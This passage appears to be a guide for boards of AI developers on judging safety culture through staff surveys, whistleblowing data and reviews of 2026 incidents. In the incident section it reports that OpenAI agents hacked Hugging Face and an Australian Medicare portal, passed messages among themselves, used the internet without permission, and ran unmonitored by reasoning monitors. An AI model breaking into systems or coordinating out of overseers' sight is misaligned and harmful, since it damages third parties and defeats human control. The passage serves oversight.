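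### Whom to ask and how to protect them

The company should invite everyone to take the survey, because a sample would leave too few answers from small teams. It should include executives, so the board can compare their answers with their staff's, and long-term contractors, who were among the most critical respondents at Texas City.

Staff will answer honestly only if they believe nobody can trace their replies. An outside firm should host the survey and keep the raw data, since an AI developer employs many people who could match a reply to a login. When the Baker Panel surveyed BP's staff, they could reply online or on paper, and 61 per cent chose paper. The panel also promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15 people.

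A minimum group size for reporting results does not protect people if someone can subtract one result from another. Suppose 20 of a department's 30 respondents feel safe raising concerns, as do 15 of the 18 respondents on one of its two teams. The firm withholds the other team's result because it has only 12 respondents, but anyone can work out that 5 of them feel safe and 7 do not. The firm should withhold the larger team's result as well and report only the department's.

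If all 16 members of a team disagree that they can challenge their manager, reporting 100 per cent would reveal how each of them answered. The firm can report "more than 90 per cent" instead. Written comments can also identify their authors, so the firm should summarise them in its own words. If a team has fewer than 15 members, the firm can combine its results with those of a team that does similar work, and an independent assessor can offer its members private interviews.

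### A worked example

Suppose that 3,400 people at an AI developer answer the survey, and 86 per cent of them feel safe raising concerns. On the 40-member team that tests models for dangerous abilities, 28 people reply and 17 of them, or 61 per cent, feel safe. That is far below the company's figure, but directors may wonder whether so few answers can show a real difference.

Chance accounts for some of the gap. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95 per cent interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the 28 answers reasonably well. Here it runs from about 42 to 76 per cent, which is very wide but still excludes 86 per cent.

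The interval assumes that the 12 people who did not answer resemble the 28 who did. They may have been on holiday, or too nervous to reply. The board can avoid this assumption by calculating the result for both extremes. If all 12 feel safe, the total is 29 out of 40, or 73 per cent. If none do, it is 17 out of 40, or 43 per cent. Even the higher figure is 13 points below the company's.

The company-wide average hides this. Of the 3,372 respondents outside the team, 2,907 (86.2 per cent) feel safe, so including the team changes the average by about 0.2 points. Even if nobody on the team felt safe, the average would be 85.5 per cent.

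The team's result is strong evidence if the board had asked for its figures in advance, but weaker if someone found it by searching the spreadsheet for the lowest score. If everyone in the company had the same 86 per cent chance of feeling safe, a team with 28 respondents would score this low about one time in 1,200. But 3,400 respondents make up about 120 groups of that size, and the chance that at least one would score this low by luck is about 10 per cent. A safety committee should therefore name the teams that matter most, such as model testing and security, before the survey opens.

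The same caution applies to improvements. If just three more of the 28 people felt safe the following year, the score would rise from 61 to 71 per cent. The board should find out what changed for the team before it praises anyone for the rise.

### What the board should receive

As with an independent assessment, the survey firm's report should reach the safety committee and the chief executive together. It should contain:

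- the exact wording of every statement, and the number of people behind each percentage;
- the response rate and results for each team that the committee named in advance;
- separate figures for "disagree" and "don't know";
- results by job level, with managers next to the people they manage;
- the main themes of the written comments;
- what managers did about the previous survey, and whether those teams' answers changed.

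Directors also need to decide what counts as a bad result. The Baker Panel did not accept 60 or 75 per cent favourable answers as good enough where an accident could be catastrophic. It thought that unfavourable answers close to 20 per cent deserved more attention from managers, and that anything above 25 per cent needed particular attention. In the worked example, at most 14 per cent of the company answered unfavourably, so the company as a whole would pass. In the testing team, 11 people did not say they felt safe. If all of them disagreed with the statement, 39 per cent of the team answered unfavourably. If four of them answered "don't know" and the rest disagreed, 25 per cent did. The board would want to follow up either way, but in the second case it might start by asking whether anyone on the team had ever tried to raise a concern.

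### What can distort the answers

Managers can coach their staff without meaning harm, for example by mentioning before the survey that the results go to the board. The company should keep team scores out of pay and appraisals, and the survey firm can ask respondents whether anyone suggested how to answer. Survey fatigue is harder to detect, because a tired respondent may still answer every question. A short questionnaire can reduce it, as can telling staff within a few weeks what they said and what will change. If nothing will change, managers should explain why.

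Fear is the worst problem for a survey, since the most frightened employees are the least likely to reply. In 2024 current and former staff of AI developers signed a public letter asking for better whistleblower protection. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*. The letter followed the disclosure of exit agreements under which departing staff who criticised OpenAI could allegedly lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that the company would change the agreement, but staff who remember the agreement may still doubt a promise of anonymity.

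Directors can compare the survey with what staff say elsewhere. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). If staff share worries with one another but not in the survey, its results are incomplete. But the chat could also reflect a healthy climate, and the newspaper reported that some AI workers were taking their concerns to top executives. Asking staff where they took their last concern would help a board tell which is the case.

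Loyalty and money may also bias the answers. Staff who joined because they thought the company was more careful than its competitors may be reluctant to rate it poorly. Many also own shares. Anthropic's fell below their $83 issue price within a week of the company's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares has reason to worry that a leaked survey would lower the price, even if the survey is anonymous. The effect is plausible but difficult to measure. It should affect questions about events less than questions about the company's values, because misreporting whether a test ran its full length takes more effort than giving a generous opinion.

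Fast hiring can distort the trend in a survey's results. Suppose 80 per cent of a company's 1,500 staff feel safe raising concerns one year. By the next year, only 76 per cent of those same people do, but the company has hired another 1,500, of whom 92 per cent feel safe. The overall score rises to 84 per cent, so the chief executive can truthfully report an improvement of four points even though fewer of the original staff feel safe. Asking people how long they have worked at the company, in broad bands, can separate the two groups without identifying anyone.

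## Reading speak-up data

Speak-up data cover the concerns that staff raised through internal channels, how the company handled them, and what happened to the people who raised them. Surveys, by contrast, ask staff whether they would raise a concern. Large AI developers already collect some speak-up data because California's SB 53 requires them to share certain disclosures with their directors every quarter. The records are easy to obtain but hard to interpret. If the number of reports falls, there may be fewer problems, or staff may have stopped reporting them.

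### Seven measures and their benchmarks

NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, and every year it publishes statistics from its customers' records. The latest edition, *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX also sells custom benchmarks, and it profits if boards come to see a large number of reports as a healthy sign. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, has no such commercial interest. It asked 134 companies about the year to June 2025 and published their answers without verifying them (ASIC, 2025).

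| Measure | How to calculate it | NAVEX | ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | Reports through all channels, divided by employees, times 100 | 1.65 (median) | 0.22 (median) |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports divided by all reports | 55% (median) | Over half |
| Substantiation rate | Reports found wholly or partly true, divided by reports closed with a finding | 44% (median) | 24% (average) |
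| Days to close | Calendar days from receiving a report to closing it | 28 (median) | 49 (average) |
| Retaliation claims | Reports alleging punishment for speaking up, divided by all reports | 1.2% | About 3% |
| Outcomes for reporters | Share of named reporters who left or lost pay, rank or duties within a year, next to the share for similar colleagues | Not published | Not published |
| Concerns raised outside formal channels | Concerns from conversations, emails and letters, divided by all recorded concerns | 41% came by routes other than a hotline or web form | 31% |

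The two medians for reports per 100 employees differ more than sevenfold. A company of Anthropic's size, with about 5,300 staff, would receive about 87 reports a year at NAVEX's rate and about 12 at ASIC's. Much of the gap probably comes from which organisations and reports each source counts. NAVEX's median excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, while 30 of ASIC's companies had none. NAVEX also counts every kind of report, including questions, whereas ASIC asked about designated whistleblower channels. Neither source gives separate figures for AI developers, so a board will learn more by comparing its company's rate with its rates in previous years than with either median.

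Report counts can be compared over time only if the definitions stay the same. NAVEX customers that log conversations, emails and letters had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, against 1.06 for those that log only hotline and web form reports. A company could therefore double its count by changing which reports it logs.

The substantiation rate is just as easy to change. NAVEX's formula leaves out cases closed for lack of information. Suppose a company closes 40 cases in a year, of which 12 are substantiated, 13 are unsubstantiated and 15 have too little information to decide. The formula gives 12 out of 25, or 48 per cent, but only 30 per cent of all closed cases were substantiated. Directors should see all three counts, since an investigator who gives up early can make the rate look better.

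Closing cases quickly is not always a good sign either. In ASIC's sample, companies whose investigations took an average of under three weeks substantiated 15 per cent of them, while slower companies substantiated between 26 and 33 per cent. Only four companies were that fast, so the comparison is weak, but hurried investigators would plausibly miss things. NAVEX warns that some cases closed on the day they arrive have only been moved to another department, which is still working on them.

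Anonymous reports are harder to investigate. In NAVEX's data, investigators substantiated about a third of them and about half of the named ones. One reason may be that only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters returned to the system, where investigators could have asked them questions. A rising share of anonymous reports could mean that staff trust their managers less, or that the company has just introduced a web form, since 71 per cent of web reports are anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, puts the overall share of anonymous reports at 56 per cent, close to NAVEX's figure.

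Retaliation claims need the most care. NAVEX's customers substantiated only 16 per cent of them. Some claims are surely mistaken, but motive is also hard to prove, because a manager who marks somebody down for speaking up will rarely write that in the appraisal. A committee should read every retaliation claim, whatever the investigator decided.

Directors may also receive a chart labelled "outcomes" that covers only what happened to the accused. In NAVEX's data, about a third of substantiated cases ended in discipline and 14 per cent in no action. Those figures are useful, but staff deciding whether to speak up will look at what happened to colleagues who did so before them.

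### Why a low count is ambiguous

The number of reports a board sees depends on how much goes wrong and how willing staff are to report it, and directors see neither directly. If 40 things go wrong at one AI developer in a year and staff report a quarter of them, while 20 go wrong at another and staff report half, each board sees ten reports.

Six of the companies in ASIC's sample that received no reports had more than 2,500 employees. The regulator accepts that a company can receive few or no reports for harmless reasons, such as a low-risk business or managers who settle problems early. Its data suggest that employees' willingness to report also matters. Among companies with 5,000 or more staff, those that gave regular training on the reporting channel had a median of 0.45 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.05 for those that gave none. Training is unlikely to cause misconduct, so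 some of the gap is probably due to trained staff knowing where to report. Companies that train their staff may also keep better records.

Managers can easily keep the number of speak-up reports low. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies* describes executive teams whose stated goal was zero reports. A company can reach that goal by leaving staff unaware of the reporting channel or uncomfortable using it.

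Most speak-up reports at an AI developer also concern matters other than model safety. Nearly half of the reports in NAVEX's database concern workplace conduct, such as rudeness, discrimination or harassment. Product quality and safety, the category closest to a warning about a model, accounts for 0.69 per cent. At that rate, a developer with 87 reports a year would expect fewer than one about its product. A board should therefore ask for a separate count of concerns about models, expect it to be very small, and read each concern in full. If the total rises from 80 to 100, the board can conclude little about model safety without knowing what the extra 20 reports were about.

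### The hospital units that recorded more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. Trained investigators measured error rates in eight units, while she measured what staff thought of their nurse manager and their unit. Instead, units whose members gave higher ratings had higher rates of detected errors, and the gap between the extremes was more than tenfold, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

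Edmondson reasoned that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. So she had a second researcher, who didn't know her results or hypothesis, interview and observe staff in all eight units. In the interviews, some nurses thought it natural to report a drug error, while others felt on trial. The first group worked in the units with the most recorded errors.

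Keeping the second researcher uninformed was a good safeguard, because it stopped Edmondson's theory from influencing the interviews. But nobody knew the true number of errors in any unit, so the explanation rested on the interviews alone. The study also covered only eight units. If a couple of the well-led units gave more drugs, or more complicated ones, they would have had more chances to make errors, which might have produced much the same pattern.

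The differences were between small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, within the same hospital, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. This is probably the most useful finding for a board. A company-wide count could look steady while one team reports everything and another reports nothing, so directors should ask for counts by department, in groups large enough to hide who spoke up.

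The study does not show that more recorded errors are better. A ward that is short of nurses will make more mistakes and, if its manager treats staff well, record more of them. Drug errors are also frequent, and nurses often notice them soon after they happen, whereas everyone who could report a flaw in an AI model may miss it, however safe they feel speaking up.

### More reports and fewer lawsuits

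The largest study of speak-up data, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), covers nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, rather than AI developers in particular. It examines how actively each company used its system, based on measures such as the number of reports and the amount of information in them, and what legal trouble followed.

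Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* links a rise of one standard deviation in the use of internal reporting systems, roughly the step from a typical company to one in the busiest sixth, to 3.8 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 9.1 per cent less in total settlements the next year. The link was stronger over three years. The effect is still small for any one company, about one fewer lawsuit for a firm that would otherwise face 26.

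The design has limits that a board should know about:

- **Cause.** The researchers observed companies and did not assign some of them to encourage reports. Companies with busier systems were also older and more profitable, and good managers could produce both a trusted channel and fewer lawsuits.
- **Source of the data.** Stubben and Welch are university academics, but the records came from NAVEX and covered 2004 to 2017, as Welch explains in NAVEX's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*. NAVEX uses the results to promote its products.
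- **Outcome.** Lawsuits and settlements measure trouble for the company. An AI developer could settle every staff grievance early, stay out of court and still release a dangerous model.

In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary for a Columbia Law School blog, Stubben and Welch (2018) argue that more reports do not necessarily indicate more problems, and instead indicate that managers are trying to get ahead of them. The first claim follows from the data, but the second is too strong as a guide to a single company, where a sudden jump in reports might mean that something has gone badly wrong. A board that treated every rise as good news would make the same kind of mistake as executives who aim for zero reports.

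### A fall from six reports to one

Suppose staff made six reports about model safety last quarter and one this quarter. Before concluding that staff have become afraid or that the safety team has fixed the problems, the safety committee should work out how often chance alone would produce a drop like this.

If nothing had changed, each of the seven reports would have been equally likely to arrive in either quarter, which gives 128 equally likely arrangements. Seven of these put exactly one report in the second quarter, and one puts none there, for a total of eight. The committee would have been just as struck by a rise from one to six, so the eight arrangements with one report or none in the first quarter count as well. The probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore 16 in 128, or one in eight.

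A one-in-eight chance is too high for the board to conclude that anything has changed, but low enough to justify some questions. Waiting for more data would give a clearer answer. If 12 reports came in one half-year and two in the next, chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 77. But waiting would take six months, and if staff had become afraid to speak up, the committee would want to know sooner.

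The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. If four of the six came from colleagues complaining about the same cancelled test, the first quarter had only three separate concerns. The count then fell from three to one, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance more often than not.

The committee could find out most of what it needs within a couple of weeks:

- Does the channel work? Somebody can file a test report and see who answers.
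- Did the company launch a model in the first quarter, when more people were testing and had more to worry about?
- Has the person who logged concerns left, or has the company changed what it counts?
- Did the company discipline or dismiss anyone who had made a report, or start a hunt for a leaker?
- Are staff now taking the same concerns to team leads or to a chat channel?

A quarter with no reports needs the same caution. A company that averages three reports a quarter will get none in a quarter about once every five years by chance.

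### Checking closed cases

Counts cannot show whether the company handled a concern well, but the case files can. In ASIC's survey, the number of disclosures was the item that companies most often reported to senior management, so a board that wants more will usually have to ask. A whistleblowers' champion, the role that the UK's conduct regulator created for banks and insurers, would be the natural director to run the review. It could work like this:

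1. The committee takes the full list of cases closed in the past year from the case system, including those closed for lack of information and those passed to human resources. It does not accept a selection from managers.
2. It sets aside for full reading every case that accuses an executive, alleges retaliation or concerns the safety of a model. It then draws a random sample of the rest.
3. A reviewer from outside the team that handled the cases, such as an internal auditor or an outside investigator, compares what the person reported with what the company investigated.
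4. The reviewer checks who investigated, whether that person worked for anyone named in the report, and whether the evidence supports the finding.
5. The reviewer checks that the remedy exists. If the file records that the company lengthened its safety tests, the log for the next release should show longer tests.
6. The reviewer asks the reporter whether anybody explained the result, and compares the reporter's pay, rating and duties before the report and a year later.

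Boards are likely to learn the most by comparing each report with its investigation. Suppose a tester complains that a manager cut a test from ten days to three. The investigator asks whether the manager broke a written rule, finds that no rule set a minimum, and closes the case as unsubstantiated. The finding is accurate, but nobody checked whether three days were enough.

A random sample of ten cases is likely to catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If the company handled ten of its 40 closed cases badly, the sample would miss all of them only about one time in 28. If it handled just two badly, the sample would miss both more than half the time. The committee therefore reads the most serious cases in full instead of relying on the sample to include them.

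The reviewer should contact anonymous reporters only through the reporting system and should not try to identify them. Directors should receive summaries without names. If a company has only a handful of cases about models, directors may still recognise people, so the committee should agree beforehand not to discuss individual cases with executives.

### When staff go public

Some concerns never enter the company's records, or are also raised outside the company, as when staff resign and explain why, sign open letters or talk to reporters. A board can log these events alongside the internal figures, but it first has to know whether people were free to speak.

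Before mid-2024, people leaving OpenAI were not entirely free to criticize it, because their exit agreements allegedly put critics' shares at risk. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce them. While such terms apply, silence from former staff is not evidence that they were content. Jan Leike's resignation, also in May 2024, shows a different problem. He wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, so he had been able to raise his concerns, but they had not changed what the company did.

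Public departures continued in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left and wrote in a letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur, 2026, *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings*). In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, over the risk of human extinction, drew far more attention (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). After leaving OpenAI, David Robinson argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

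These events could mean that internal channels have failed. The messages in Anthropic's staff chat after Coxon resigned suggest that many people shared his worry before anyone outside heard it. The Irish Times reported that staff at several developers were meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organise. They might not have done so if they had trusted their managers to act.

The same evidence could equally mean that staff feel free to speak. Some had taken their worries straight to top executives, and Sam Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. A petition called "Pacing the Frontier" gathered 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, according to a count by three former colleagues, and frightened people rarely sign petitions in such numbers. The private dinners also have an innocent explanation, because staff from competing companies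 cannot meet in any one company's chat.

A board can test the two readings by looking at what each person wanted. Coxon and Robinson were arguing about the whole industry, and no company's hotline could have settled that. If a tester goes to the press about a test that a manager cancelled, the company could have dealt with the complaint, and directors should find out whether the tester first tried to report it internally. They can also compare how often safety staff and other researchers leave, and check whether people who signed letters later received normal pay rises.

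A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 is harder to interpret. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote to its Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They say in the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they acted within the company's norms as they then stood and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for his communications with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

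OpenAI denies this. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes. They also said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot check either account, because OpenAI has not published the investigation and the researchers are describing their own conduct.

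The committee's members are better placed because they can ask for the investigation file and the policies in force on the day of each alleged breach. They can find out whether other staff who dealt with outside evaluators in the same way kept their jobs. They can also ask who made the decision, and whether the researchers had raised concerns about that person's work.

The dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI is right about the facts. Nuclear regulators call a workplace a "chilled environment" when staff hold back concerns for fear of the consequences. A justified dismissal can make staff afraid if they do not know which rule their colleague broke. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The committee could require that without deciding who is telling the truth, and then watch whether reports and contacts with evaluators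 fall over the following months.

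## Checking culture against incidents and release decisions

Surveys and speak-up records show a board what staff think and what they chose to report. To learn what the company did when safety and the schedule conflicted, directors can study past decisions using documents that staff wrote at the time. Enough is public about several incidents in 2026 to show how much a board can learn this way.

### Why decisions are better evidence than opinions

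Delaying a launch for safety reasons is stronger evidence of safety culture than a chief executive's statement that safety comes first, which is easy to make. A delay costs revenue and disappoints everyone who worked towards the date, so it shows that safety has outweighed those things at least once. Similarly, an email in which a tester objected to a rushed launch, and the reply she received, are firmer evidence than her survey answer that she would object.

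Leaders' statements are also hard to interpret. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in late 2026 that models had become so capable that developers had to think about safety, security and alignment, and that this was new and a big cultural change. He may have meant that companies had neglected safety until then, or that teams that used to leave it to specialists no longer can. A director could tell which only by looking at what those teams did.

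Release decisions can also be misleading evidence of safety culture, because a company may have several reasons for the same choice. Managers may later attribute a delay to caution when the software was unfinished. A company may also have few open conflicts to study because its product and safety staff settle their differences early. A board therefore needs to examine several cases, using records made before each outcome was known.

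### How to review a decision

The safety committee should pick decisions where safety and schedule pulled in different directions, such as a release after a poor test result or a return to training after a fault. A reviewer who does not work for the managers involved could then take these steps:

1. Rebuild the timeline from messages, tickets, test logs and minutes before interviewing anyone, because people remember events in the light of what followed.
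2. Mark every objection, with who made it, who received it, what evidence it rested on and what changed as a result.
3. Interview the people involved one at a time, and ask each what test result would have stopped the launch. If nobody can name one, the test was probably a formality.
4. Compare the timeline with the paper that the board received, and note what the paper left out.
5. Check what has happened since to the people who objected.

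Suppose a model fails a safety test three days before launch. The head of product asks whether the test is reliable, and the team reruns it with different settings. The model passes, and the board paper reports that it passed all its tests. Each step is defensible because unreliable tests are common. The reviewer should ask whether the team has ever rerun a test that a model passed. If the team questions only bad results, the launch schedule is influencing how it judges evidence.

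### How long bad news takes to travel

Escalation time is how long bad news takes to reach someone who can act on it. For each incident, the reviewer looks for the dates when it happened, when someone at the company noticed, when a manager with the power to stop the work found out, when the safety committee heard, and when the company told whoever was affected. A long gap before anyone noticed usually points to poor monitoring. Later delays are better evidence about culture, because someone at the company already knew about the incident.

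Two incidents at OpenAI show the difference. In July 2026, agents running on its experimental models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In June, another of its agents, which had been researching medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health scheme. The Hugging Face dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the Medicare dates come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises.

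| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from break-in to discovery | 9 | Up to 54 |
| Days from discovery to notice | Less than 1 | At least 29 |

OpenAI found the Medicare access only when it went back through billions of past training and evaluation runs, so the first delay was mostly a failure of monitoring. The later delay of at least 29 days came after its security team had documented the case. OpenAI then emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before the agency's staff dealt with the message. An ordinary software flaw might have been handled the same way, but an AI agent breaking into a government system deserved a phone call. OpenAI's response therefore falls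 short of INSAG's definition of safety culture, under which attention should match significance.

On 26 August, after discovering the Medicare access but before reporting it, OpenAI publicly promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern. The people who wrote the promise may not have known about the portal, which would itself suggest that information moved slowly inside the company.

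The dates do not show what happened during those 29 days. Staff may have spent them verifying the case, waiting for lawyers or sorting through many other cases. The Australian government was also slow, as the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Slow escalation is common in large organisations and does not prove that people were careless.

In October, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and acknowledged that the company should have alerted the government sooner. In November the Australian government called the disclosure inadequate and, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory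 reporting of such incidents. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not appear before the committee. The headline of Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) presents this as avoiding the full public glare, but his absence is weak evidence about how the company treats warnings from its own staff.

Kwon told the committee that real-time monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to report a similar case to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but the company chose the example and knew it was under scrutiny in Australia. A director could ask how long OpenAI took to report each case since September and examine the slowest first.

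### What the Hugging Face incident shows about OpenAI

On 24 July, OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee therefore knew about the attack within four days of the company discovering it, but an earlier warning had not been passed on as effectively.

In late May, one OpenAI team noticed that an agent was leaving messages for other agents and using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 5 July, after an internal software service failed, responders found unusual activity there and opened a security incident. They rebuilt the service and had it running within six hours, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message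 board, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within a week.

The decision to resume testing most deserves review, because OpenAI made it before anyone outside the company was watching. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If those rules needed clarifying, staff in July may not have known who was responsible for deciding to resume.

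The public account shows that a warning failed to reach the people who needed it for at least five weeks, but it doesn't explain why. The team that saw the first signs may have reported them and received no answer, told someone who had no duty to pass the news on, or thought the behaviour was odd but harmless. Ignoring the team's report would be a serious fault in the culture, whereas a misjudgement by the team might call only for better training. The committee could probably find out which happened in an afternoon by talking to the team.

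OpenAI also had monitoring software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A reviewer should find out whether anyone asked for those tests to be monitored and, if so, who refused.

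The outside report covers different questions. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the scope of their investigation as 26 June to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a narrower window of 7 to 13 July, the focus of the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both windows exclude the team's sighting in May and the days when OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the reviewers back twice for more data, as a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* pointed out.

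The reviewers set out to study the agents rather than the managers. OpenAI's own report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Outsiders can therefore read in some detail how the agents argued with one another, but not about any argument among staff over restarting the tests. The safety committee oversaw OpenAI's review and can ask for an account of the staff's reasoning.

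California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. A study of culture has to establish whether the company ignored the signs or missed them, but the attorney general can call the testing unsafe without settling that question. No court has tested these allegations.

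The complaint and OpenAI's report also describe the discovery differently. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it became aware only after Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's timeline, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company contacted Hugging Face the next day and worked out the connection. Directors can check these accounts against the original alert and emails.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If similar incidents happen at every developer, one incident is little help in telling a good safety culture from a bad one. The company's culture may still be bad, since its competitors may share the same bad habits.

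### Pauses, disclosures and a withheld model

After the attack, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models intended for release. It said the extra security work added significant cost and delay to its research. According to Infobae, Altman said a quarter of its product engineers moved to security work. He also recalled learning the scale of the incident from a message in which a security team member wrote that they had never seen anything like it.

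These actions are better evidence than a speech because they were expensive. They show that OpenAI can stop training and that an alarming message can reach the chief executive. But the company acted after a public attack, while regulators and customers were demanding a response, so its actions do not show that a tester's private doubt could stop a run. The events of May and early July suggest that it might not have. A reviewer could look for pauses OpenAI made before July, when no outsider knew there was a problem.

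At the end of September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, citing security problems, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on a report in *Fortune*. Withholding a finished model is a clearer sacrifice than promising to test it longer, but OpenAI announced the decision during the worst publicity it had faced, and the announcement does not show who pressed for it. The committee would want the date of the first worrying test result, the planned launch date at that point, and any messages arguing for release. It could also check whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar test results.

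In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the attack and found no similar cases at Australian sites. Looking for bad news on that scale and publishing some of it is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have looked, or disclosed what it found, if OpenAI had not been in the headlines first. Directors can check when staff first knew about each breach and whether anyone had proposed publishing it before July.

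### Hearing from staff directly

Documents cannot explain why somebody did not write anything, so directors also need to talk to junior staff without their managers. The directors should draw names from the staff list themselves and add people who appear in the latest decision review. Managers should not see the list or ask afterwards what people said. Some useful questions are:

- When did your team last cut a safety test short, and who agreed to it?
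- What was the last bad news you passed upwards, and what did you hear back?
- What do you think the board was told about the last launch?

Directors can compare the answers to the last question with their board papers. If a junior tester believes the board knew about a failed test but the papers do not mention it, someone between the tester and the board left it out.

If two directors each held six half-hour conversations a day, four days a year, they would meet 48 people, less than 1 per cent of a company the size of Anthropic. That is too few to estimate how common a problem is. But if they chose people at random and one employee in 20 had seen a safety test cut short, they would have a better than nine in ten chance of meeting at least one who had. They should treat what they hear as a lead to check against records, because a junior employee may know little about the reasons for a decision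 or may want a director's support in a quarrel.

The human resources department usually runs exit interviews, and someone who needs a reference has little reason to be frank with it. A committee member or an outside interviewer should offer a conversation to everyone who leaves the testing, safety and security teams, and another one six months later. The company should confirm in writing that no confidentiality agreement prevents them from speaking freely in these conversations. The interviewer can ask which decision made the person start looking for another job, and compare the answer with the reason that human resources recorded. A single leaver may be bitter, but if four people from different teams name the same launch, the committee should review that decision next.

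The offer should include people the company has dismissed. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The committee could learn from those two how managers handled the investigation, even if it concluded the dismissals were fair.

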